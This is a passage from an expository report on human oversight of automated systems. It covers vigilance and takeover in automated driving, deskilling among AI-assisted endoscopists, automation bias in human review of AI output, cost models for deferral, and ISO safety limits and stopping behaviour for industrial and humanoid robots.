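Nobody should apply Mackworth's percentages to cars, because a driver watching a changing road has more to see than someone watching a pointer on a blank dial. But his task was easier in one respect than supervising a reliable machine, because signals came 24 times an hour, whereas a driver might need to take over from a reliable car only once in many months. Most takeover experiments cannot detect this kind of decline because the first request comes within minutes. Wang and colleagues instead had participants sit through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving before each request, since long spells with little to do make drivers sleepy and less ready to act. Technical failures left only 33 usable takeovers, too few to draw firm conclusions about the warnings they were testing.

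In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge took Mackworth's work to show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which almost nothing happens. If so, an operator cannot monitor for rare faults, and designers have to give that job to an automatic alarm. Someone must then notice when the alarm itself has failed, which is even rarer. She also warned that a good automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the operator sees nothing unusual until the controller can no longer compensate. She advised that automatic systems should fail in an obvious way.

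Driver monitoring checks whether the driver is paying attention. A camera in the dashboard follows the driver's eyes and head, and the car sounds a warning or slows down if the driver looks away for too long. This could catch a driver who is looking at a phone, as the safety driver was before a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to Liang and colleagues, where drivers are looking strongly predicts how late they will respond, but cameras have trouble in poor light or when something blocks the view of the face. Sensors that measure heart rate and similar signals might reveal a wandering mind, though movement and electrical noise easily disturb them.

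A driver can look at the road without paying attention to it. Bainbridge described the same problem in plants, where managers used to make operators write down instrument readings at regular intervals to keep them alert, and found that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Driver monitoring is still worth having, because a driver who is looking ahead has at least a chance of seeing the danger. But it only deals with the worst inattention, not the milder kind that Mackworth measured.

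A supervisor who notices a fault at once may still not know enough to respond. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They kept a current picture of the plant in their heads and used it to judge what would happen next. Someone who has left the work to a machine has no such picture and must build one during the emergency. A driver who has 7 seconds to take over must work out the positions and speeds of nearby cars in that time.

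### Losing practice

Lack of practice makes taking over even harder. Bainbridge argued that skills decay when people stop using them, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may in effect be a beginner again. Such a person tends to overcorrect, wait to see the result of each adjustment and take longer to steady the process. Yet the operator usually has to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. She also worried about the next generation of supervisors, who would never have learned by running the plant manually as the first had.

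The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now analyze the camera's video and draw a box around anything suspicious. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

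Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors perform without AI software once they are used to it. Four Polish clinics had introduced the software at the end of 2021 for a trial in which they switched it on or off according to the date, so doctors who used AI on some days worked without it on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

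After the clinics started using AI, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. On days when the software was on, the rate was 25.3%, which was also lower than before the clinics had AI. Comparing only days with and without the software would therefore suggest that AI helped, and would miss the overall decline. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

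The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that the clinics' workload nearly doubled, from 795 examinations to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. In a later exchange of letters in the same journal, Budzyń and colleagues said their work generated hypotheses that needed proper trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how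 AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study.

A Norwegian trial has since tested the idea. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, and showed no clear gain or loss after it was removed. The results are compatible with a modest decline among the experienced doctors, but probably not with one as large as in Poland, although the two studies measured different things.

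Both results could be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. On that reading, doctors search the screen less actively when they expect a box to appear, and search properly again when they know that none will. This would be good news for medical training but less so for emergencies. If the software fails in the middle of a working day, the doctor is in the same position as the Polish doctors and has no time to get back into the habit of searching properly.

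The usual remedy is to make people practise without the machine. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduled work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, so that combined figures do not conceal a decline in either. They see nothing wrong with doctors shifting their effort to tasks the software does not do, as long as the hospital preserves the skills it will need when the software fails.

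The Polish clinics already had something close to this, since their doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, but detection still fell. If the decline was real, unaided work was not enough to prevent it, and doctors may also need feedback on what they missed, as Mackworth's watchers did.

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or train on a simulator where that is impossible. Airlines have a similar concern about hand flying, which drew public attention after the crash of Air France 447. Simulators are good for practising basic control and known emergencies. Bainbridge thought operators also need general strategies for diagnosing faults that nobody foresaw, which training in set responses will not teach them. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which almost never need a person to step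 in, may need the most spending on training.

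## Does human review improve AI decisions when there is time for it?

A driver may fail to take over simply because seven seconds is too short, but a radiologist with an afternoon to read scans has time to review an AI's output. Lee assumes that human review can only help in data analysis, because she expects experts and software to correct each other's mistakes. Researchers have tested many times whether such review helps by measuring how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do when they can see the AI's output.

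### What people add on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, combined 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks included diagnosing patients, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision, as a reviewer does.

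The experiments used different scoring systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g* ≈ (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. A *g* of zero means that adding the AI, or adding the person, made no difference. They calculated 370 of these effects, first against people working alone and then against whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone.

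| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
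| The same, in tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Nearly all the loss came from cases where the AI was better than the person. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, while people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's advice. When the same researchers used the same design for identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for overruling software that is usually right.

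Comparing a human-AI team with the better of the two working alone is a demanding test. An organisation has to measure both to know which is better, and in some fields it may not be free to use the AI alone. In that case, what matters is the gain over people alone. Most of the experiments also counted every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a few very serious errors, as in radiology.

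### Newer models

Most of those experiments used AI that predates chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). So better models have not removed the problem, and there is reason to expect them to make it worse. As AI improves, it will more often outperform the person, and the 2024 analysis found losses in those cases.

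*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which researchers gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors failed to benefit from a model that outscored them, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

In some recent experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people answering questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a chatbot. People alone got 55.5% right. Working with GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Working with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored only 39% by itself, raised it by 16 points. People also improved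 on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they were doing more than copying. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI models answered 81.7% of questions correctly. The people alone got slightly more than a third right, and always using the best AI on the team would have got about three quarters right.

These people were solving problems with the AI, whereas a reviewer usually receives a finished answer and has to accept or reject it. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older set of experiments that resembles review more closely. In those experiments, 1,621 people worked either alone or with fixed AI advice and an explanation, and could not ask the AI anything. The advice helped when it was right. But a reviewer's main job is to catch the AI's errors, and on every question that the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked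 alone.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine missed. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a large nursing experiment that shows how strong this bias can be. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods gave 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses ten patient cases each. Participants saw vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They had no AI help with some cases, while for others they saw the AI's predicted chance of an emergency, its notes on which data mattered, or both.

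AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article by the same researchers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance could fall by more than 100% because the researchers scored how much more concern people showed for emergency patients than for the others. A fall of 100% means equal concern for both groups, and a larger fall means more concern for the patients who were safe. The AI misled participants on some cases that participants without AI had handled easily.

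These figures do not mean that the tool harms patients on average. On the crude assumption that every prediction is either as good as the best ones or as bad as the worst, the predictions would have to be misleading in roughly three or four cases out of ten before people did worse overall with the AI than without it. The danger is that the failures are severe and go unnoticed at the time. Morey and colleagues found that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. They do not think that participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI; the prediction seems to have changed how participants read the rest of the chart.

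Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Radiologists would meet a far lower error rate than 12 in 40 in a clinic, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled but doesn't measure how often it happens. In another trial, doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a chatbot's advice contained errors.

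Software can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. When ten British breast-screening readers examined scans containing cancers that the software had failed to mark, they found a median of 71% of the cancers without the software and 39% with it. The readers apparently took the absence of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer.

People also defer to other people. In one experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Replacing the AI with a senior colleague would therefore not solve the problem, though the colleague might make different mistakes.

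Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how AI help changes the errors that people catch. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a chatbot was lying, and took the majority answer of three people for each question. On questions that Anthropic's model Sonnet had got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when Sonnet gave them three possible answers with reasons. Accuracy fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%, with a second method in which Google's Gemini split the task into smaller parts. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with help did better on the questions that the models had got right. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would therefore not notice that its reviewers were catching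 far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

The pattern matches the results from nurses and radiologists. However, Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to show cause and effect, and they deliberately chose tasks on which AI often fails.

### Explanations, evidence and pauses

The usual remedy is to have the AI explain its answers so that the reviewer can spot bad reasoning. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the nursing experiment, participants paid little attention to the AI's notes once they had seen its prediction, even when the notes contradicted it. The 2026 meta-analysis found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation, but this result is exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. An explanation can also make decisions worse if it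 persuades people of a wrong answer.

People benefit more from evidence they can check. American courts issue many default judgments, in which a company wins a debt case because the person it sued never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) found that staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles had about four minutes to check each case file, which averaged about 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements. Of 188 judgments that the court had granted after human review without AI, 4% had defects serious enough that it should have refused them.

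Worledge and colleagues built software that checks each requirement and highlights the passage or table in the file that supports its conclusion. In a controlled trial with 66 law students, those with the software were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on requirements that involve searching through many documents. A reviewer can check a highlighted date in seconds and see whether the software misread it, without having to follow the software's reasoning. This works for facts that are written down, but it would help less with a judgement that no single passage settles, such as whether a patient is about to deteriorate.

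Another approach is to slow people down. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made some participants commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, or wait for the AI's answer. These participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who received its advice with an explanation, though they still accepted some. They also disliked the most effective designs the most. That could be a problem in a workplace where staff can click through a delay or complain until someone removes it.

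Answering before seeing the AI's answer gives reviewers an opinion of their own to compare with it, which waiting alone does not. Organisations can also keep the two judgements separate until both are complete. In the Swedish breast-screening study ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which combining the answers of doctors and AI models beat either group alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The drawback of keeping the judgements separate is that the AI does not reduce the amount of reading people have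 to do.

### How AI allocates reading in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence that human review and AI can work well together comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which also reduced the amount of reading radiologists had to do. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to one in which AI first gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist then read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

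About 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That accounts for almost all of the reduction in readings, which the trial measured at 44%. If the other 10% of scans had two readings each, the average would be 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, or 45% fewer.

With AI, the radiologists did less reading and detected more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. They could still have been missing dangerous tumours while finding more harmless ones, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

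| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*AI support in breast cancer screening*, an announcement from Lund University, which ran the trial, describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers with AI (82 against 93). That difference could easily be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did.

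The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) gives 80.5%. Most of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of those may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, and finding them would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

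MASAI also did not test AI without radiologists, since a radiologist looked at every image. It shows that one reader with AI can safely replace two readers for most scans, but not how much that reader contributes. The British experiment showed that reviewers who rely on the software's marks risk missing cancers that it fails to mark. In MASAI that risk did not lead to a higher rate of interval cancers, perhaps because the software missed far fewer cancers than it did in a test set that researchers had filled with its failures.

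### Deferral: passing on the uncertain cases

MASAI varied the amount of human reading but never reduced it to zero. With deferral, the system decides high-confidence cases without human review and passes the rest to a person. In the simplest version, the software attaches a confidence score to each output, and an engineer sets a threshold, say 95%. Outputs at or above the threshold take effect, and a reviewer decides the remaining cases. Raising the threshold sends more cases to people.

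Passing uncertain cases to a person works only if the software is less confident when it is wrong. Its confidence should also be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the outputs to which it assigns 95% confidence are correct. Calibration alone is not enough, because software that is right 95% of the time and assigns 95% to every output is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to pass on.

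Shi and colleagues tested rules for when current models should defer to people. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and people on 62.5%, while choosing the right answer whenever either gave it would have scored 78.0%. Some rules chose the human answer when the model's confidence was below a threshold, and others compared the model's confidence with the human's. Across 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points lower than taking every answer from whichever source was more accurate overall.

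The models' stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet was more confident in the right one 73% of the time and Gemini 68%, compared with 50% by chance. The questions were hard ones, chosen because AI often gets them wrong. Deferral should work better where most cases are easy and the software can identify the few that are not, but an organisation needs to check this on its own cases.

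MASAI's risk score avoids part of this difficulty because it measures how likely a woman is to have cancer, not how sure the software is. The second reader therefore checks the mammograms where a missed cancer is most likely, which is a sensible use of a scarce specialist even if the software's confidence is a poor guide to its errors.

### When is a review worth its cost?

To choose a threshold, an organisation has to know when a review does more good than harm. This depends on

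- *p*, the chance that the AI's output is wrong;
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer corrects it if it is wrong;
- *L*, the loss that the correction avoids;
- *c*, the cost of the reviewer's time;
- *f*, the chance that the reviewer overrules the output if it is right;
- *M*, the loss from wrongly overruling it; and
- *w*, the cost of the delay.

On average, a review pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* + *w*.

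The left side is the expected benefit of catching an error. The right side is the sum of the reviewer's pay, the expected damage from overruling correct outputs, and the cost of waiting. Suppose a reviewer costs $20 per case, catches half of the AI's errors, and wrongly overrules 1% of its correct outputs. Suppose also that each missed error or wrongly overruled output costs $10,000, and that delay costs nothing.

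| | AI wrong in 2% of cases | AI wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from corrections | $100 | $1,000 |
| Reviewer's time | $20 | $20 |
| Expected loss from overruling correct outputs | $98 | $80 |
| Net result per review | −$18 | +$900 |

At a 2% error rate, most of the cost comes from the reviewer's own mistakes. Rearranging the rule gives the error rate at which a review starts to pay:

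*p* > (*c* + *f* × *M* + *w*) / (*d* × *L* + *f* × *M*).

With these figures it is 120 / 5,100, or about 2.4%. If the software's confidence is well calibrated, the software should send a case to a human reviewer whenever its confidence is below 97.6%.

Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases, and the AI has a 20% chance of error in 1,000 of them and a 2% chance in the others. Reviewing every case gains $738,000. Reviewing only the 1,000 cases where error is more likely gains $900,000 and takes a tenth of the work, because reviewing the other 9,000 loses $162,000.

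Automation bias lowers *d*. When Shi's raters had Sonnet's help, they were right on about a fifth of the questions it had got wrong. If a reviewer catches the same share of errors, review is worth its cost only at an error rate of at least 5.7%, instead of 2.4%. A deferential reviewer also overrules fewer correct outputs, which lowers *f* and offsets some of the loss. A reviewer who approves everything costs $20 per case and changes nothing. Loss of skill and an overlong queue can lower *d* further.

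*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment errors in the main US food-assistance programme, with AI flagging suspicious cases and a person checking them. When the AI flagged 80% of the errors it was able to detect and people corrected 60% of the real errors they were shown, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. The number was also 17 when the AI flagged 60% and people corrected 80%. The reviewer's accuracy therefore matters as well as the model's, and an agency may do better to spend some of its budget on improving review than to spend it all on a better model.

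The two kinds of error rarely cause equal losses. If a missed cancer costs the equivalent of $100,000 and an unnecessary recall costs $1,000, and the other figures stay the same, review is worth its cost if the software misses a cancer in more than about one in 1,700 scans. These amounts are invented, but they show why a hospital may reasonably keep a radiologist on every scan even if the software is very accurate, while an insurer sorting small claims may not. Delay also raises the break-even error rate, from 2.4% to 4.3% in the $10,000 example if a backlog costs $100 per case.

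The rule covers only the value of catching errors, and leaves out any moral or legal reason for having a person decide.

The harder practical problem is that organisations often do not know *p*, *d* and *f*. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an independent check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how badly it performed, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. To estimate *p*, an organisation has to audit many cases, including those in which the software raised no alarm. To estimate *d* and *f*, it has to give reviewers cases with known answers, some with correct AI outputs and some with wrong ones, and count which outputs they change.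 Morey and colleagues recommend testing of this kind before a hospital uses such a tool, with good, mediocre and bad predictions scored separately so that a good average cannot hide the failures.

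## How do people supervise robots?

A warehouse robot that cannot tell which of two parcels to pick can wait for a person to choose, but if a worker steps into its path, it may have half a second to stop. Engineers therefore build two layers: a fast one, in which sensors and fixed limits slow or stop the robot without waiting for anyone, and a slow one, in which the robot stands still while a person answers a question about the task.

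### Stopping before contact

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for factory robots, ISO 10218. Its second part, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers the finished installation rather than the robot alone. The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" because whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on the job as well as the machine. An arm that is harmless carrying a box of paper tissues may be dangerous carrying a hot metal bolt (both objects are ISO's examples).

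The simplest protection is a protective stop. Light beams cross the opening to the robot's work area, and when someone breaks a beam, the controller halts the robot without waiting for a person to decide. Workers usually have an emergency button too, but Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that safety standards treat it as a supplement, so designers have to make the area safe without counting on anyone to press it. The decision to restart can wait for a person. In the work area that Ding and colleagues built, the robot stays still after a stop until someone has cleared the opening and confirmed this on a control panel.

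Speed and separation monitoring is less abrupt. A scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows as the gap shrinks and stops if it becomes too small. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of the standard and found that the formula for the smallest safe gap, which ISO first published in a separate technical specification, is now binding. In plain form it is

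*S* = *h* × (*r* + *b*) + *v* × *r* + *B* + *C* + *Z*.

Here *h* is the person's speed towards the robot and *v* is the robot's speed towards the person. The robot takes *r* seconds to react and *b* seconds to brake, and travels a distance *B* while braking. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and *Z* allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

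If nobody measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, which comes from another standard, ISO 13855. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods…*, say the figure rises to 2.0 metres per second when the gap is under half a metre, where a quick reach of the arm matters more than walking. The table applies the formula to a robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. The margins total 12 centimetres and come from *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), which used them for a small robot arm.

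| Part of the distance | Robot moving at 1 m/s | Robot moving at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's walk while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 m |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.20 m | 0.80 m |
| Margins | 0.12 m | 0.12 m |
| Smallest safe gap | 1.22 m | 2.56 m |

Doubling the robot's speed more than doubles the gap, because a faster arm takes longer to brake and travels farther while braking. The distance the person walks is the largest item in both columns, so the result depends heavily on the walking speed that engineers assume. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres in the half second the first robot takes to stop, and would reach the arm before it stopped.

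Assuming that everyone nearby is walking straight at the robot greatly reduces production. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a robot that moved objects for 15,000 seconds, just over four hours, beside a person whose movements they had recorded. With the standard calculation, the robot averaged 15% of its intended speed and completed 41 rounds. With a controller that also used the person's measured acceleration and could steer the arm around them, it completed 994 rounds. But the arm strayed far from its planned path, and in a real factory an arm that swerves to miss a person may hit something else.

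How much time a factory loses to robot stops and slowdowns depends on how often people come close. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) put cameras in two working robot areas and recorded where people went over several shifts. Operators mostly stood in one small spot, but passers-by could also set off stops. With a smaller protective zone, fewer passers-by stop the robot, but it has to move more slowly. Software replayed the recorded movements against each possible zone and chose the one that would waste the least time. In one factory it proposed shrinking the safety distance from 1.74 to 1.44 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two sites.

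The software only made a proposal, which a safety engineer had to review before anyone changed the robot's settings. In Baum and Laux's terms this is anticipatory correction, and it is the main way people control the fast layer. No one can decide within half a second whether an arm should stop, but an engineer can spend a week deciding at what distance it should start to slow down. Companies were reluctant to reopen that decision, because changing an approved layout means repeating the risk assessment, and Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit a third company. Their 9% figure therefore comes from two sites, whose owners kept the underlying data confidential, and it measures output rather than injuries or near misses.

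### When the robot is allowed to touch people

A worker and a robot cannot stay more than a metre apart if they have to hold the same part. For such jobs ISO permits power and force limiting, which allows contact as long as it does not hurt. The standard lists limits for 29 regions of the body, based on research on pain. It distinguishes between trapping a body part against something and striking one that can recoil. Hartmann and colleagues report that installers must now measure the force and pressure of possible contacts and specifically assess contact with the head and face.

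Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes. They treat the body region as a spring of stiffness *k*, which stores energy *F*²/2*k* when a force *F* compresses it. The energy available in the collision is ½*mv*², where *m* combines the moving masses of the robot and the body region: *m* = *m*₁*m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

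*v* = *F* / √(*m* × *k*).

Suppose the force limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the masses are 10 kilograms for the robot and 40 for the person. The effective combined mass is then 8 kilograms, and the robot may move at 0.34 metres per second. If the robot's moving mass is 40 kilograms, the speed limit falls to 0.21 metres per second. These inputs are invented, but they show why a heavy arm slow enough to touch people safely may be too slow to be worth buying.

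Bricher and Müller combined the two methods. Their robot works fast while people are far away and slows to a speed at which contact is tolerable when they come near. This cut the time for a screwdriving task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They used neural networks to find people in camera images, because an ordinary laser scanner cannot tell a person from a trolley. Some versions could also tell a hand from a head. They present the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. That caution is sensible, because a supervisor would have no time to notice if the network failed to detect someone.

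### Robots that fall over when the power goes off

All these protections assume that a stopped robot is a safe robot. That is nearly always true for an arm bolted to the floor, and engineers can calculate how reliably it will stop. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example in which pressing an emergency button opens two switches that cut the machine's power. Siemens used the failure rates of the parts to calculate 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or about one in 15,000 years of continuous running. Few other forms of oversight have such a precise reliability figure, but it covers only the stopping equipment, not mistakes such as setting the safety distance too short.

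A humanoid robot falls over if its power goes off while it is walking. Its safe state is standing still, and it needs working motors, sensors and software to keep standing. In this way it is more like an aircraft in flight than a factory arm. Stopping it very suddenly can also make it fall, and if the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step before it stops.

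Ding and colleagues at Siemens tested a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. Certified equipment detected an intrusion and sent the stop command within a fraction of a second, but the robot took another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest. The worst-case total was about 1.1 seconds, during which a person can walk nearly 1.8 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the person, which leaves less time before contact.

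They also cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, and every time it came to a stable stand within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a robot that fell in one such stop out of five would still complete 12 stops without a fall about 7% of the time. The manufacturer's balancing software has no established failure rate, and in August 2026 no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids existed. Until one does, the dependable protection is to keep people out of the space where a humanoid is working.

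### Robots that ask for help

Once the arm is still, a person can help the robot decide what to do. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed an influential way for robots that plan with a language model to decide when to ask. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option, and the scores add up to 1.

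The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it shows them to a person, who picks one. With a cut-off of 0.2, a robot that gave the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30 would ask, while one that gave the plastic bowl 0.85 would go ahead.

The cut-off comes from a statistical technique known as conformal prediction. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example tasks, labelled the right answer in each and recorded the score that the model had given it. Suppose the user wants the robot to be right in 85% of new tasks. Sort the 400 scores from highest to lowest and take number 341, which is 401 × 0.85 rounded up. The right answer reached that score in about 85% of the examples, so it should also do so in about 85% of new tasks of the same kind. (Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cut-off, in case the examples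 were unrepresentative by chance.)

This method works even when the model's scores are a poor guide to its accuracy, the problem that made the simpler deferral rules fail in data analysis. A poor model gives some right answers low scores, which lowers the cut-off, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. Replacing Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 raised the share of tasks that needed help from 67% to 86%, while the plans stayed as accurate.

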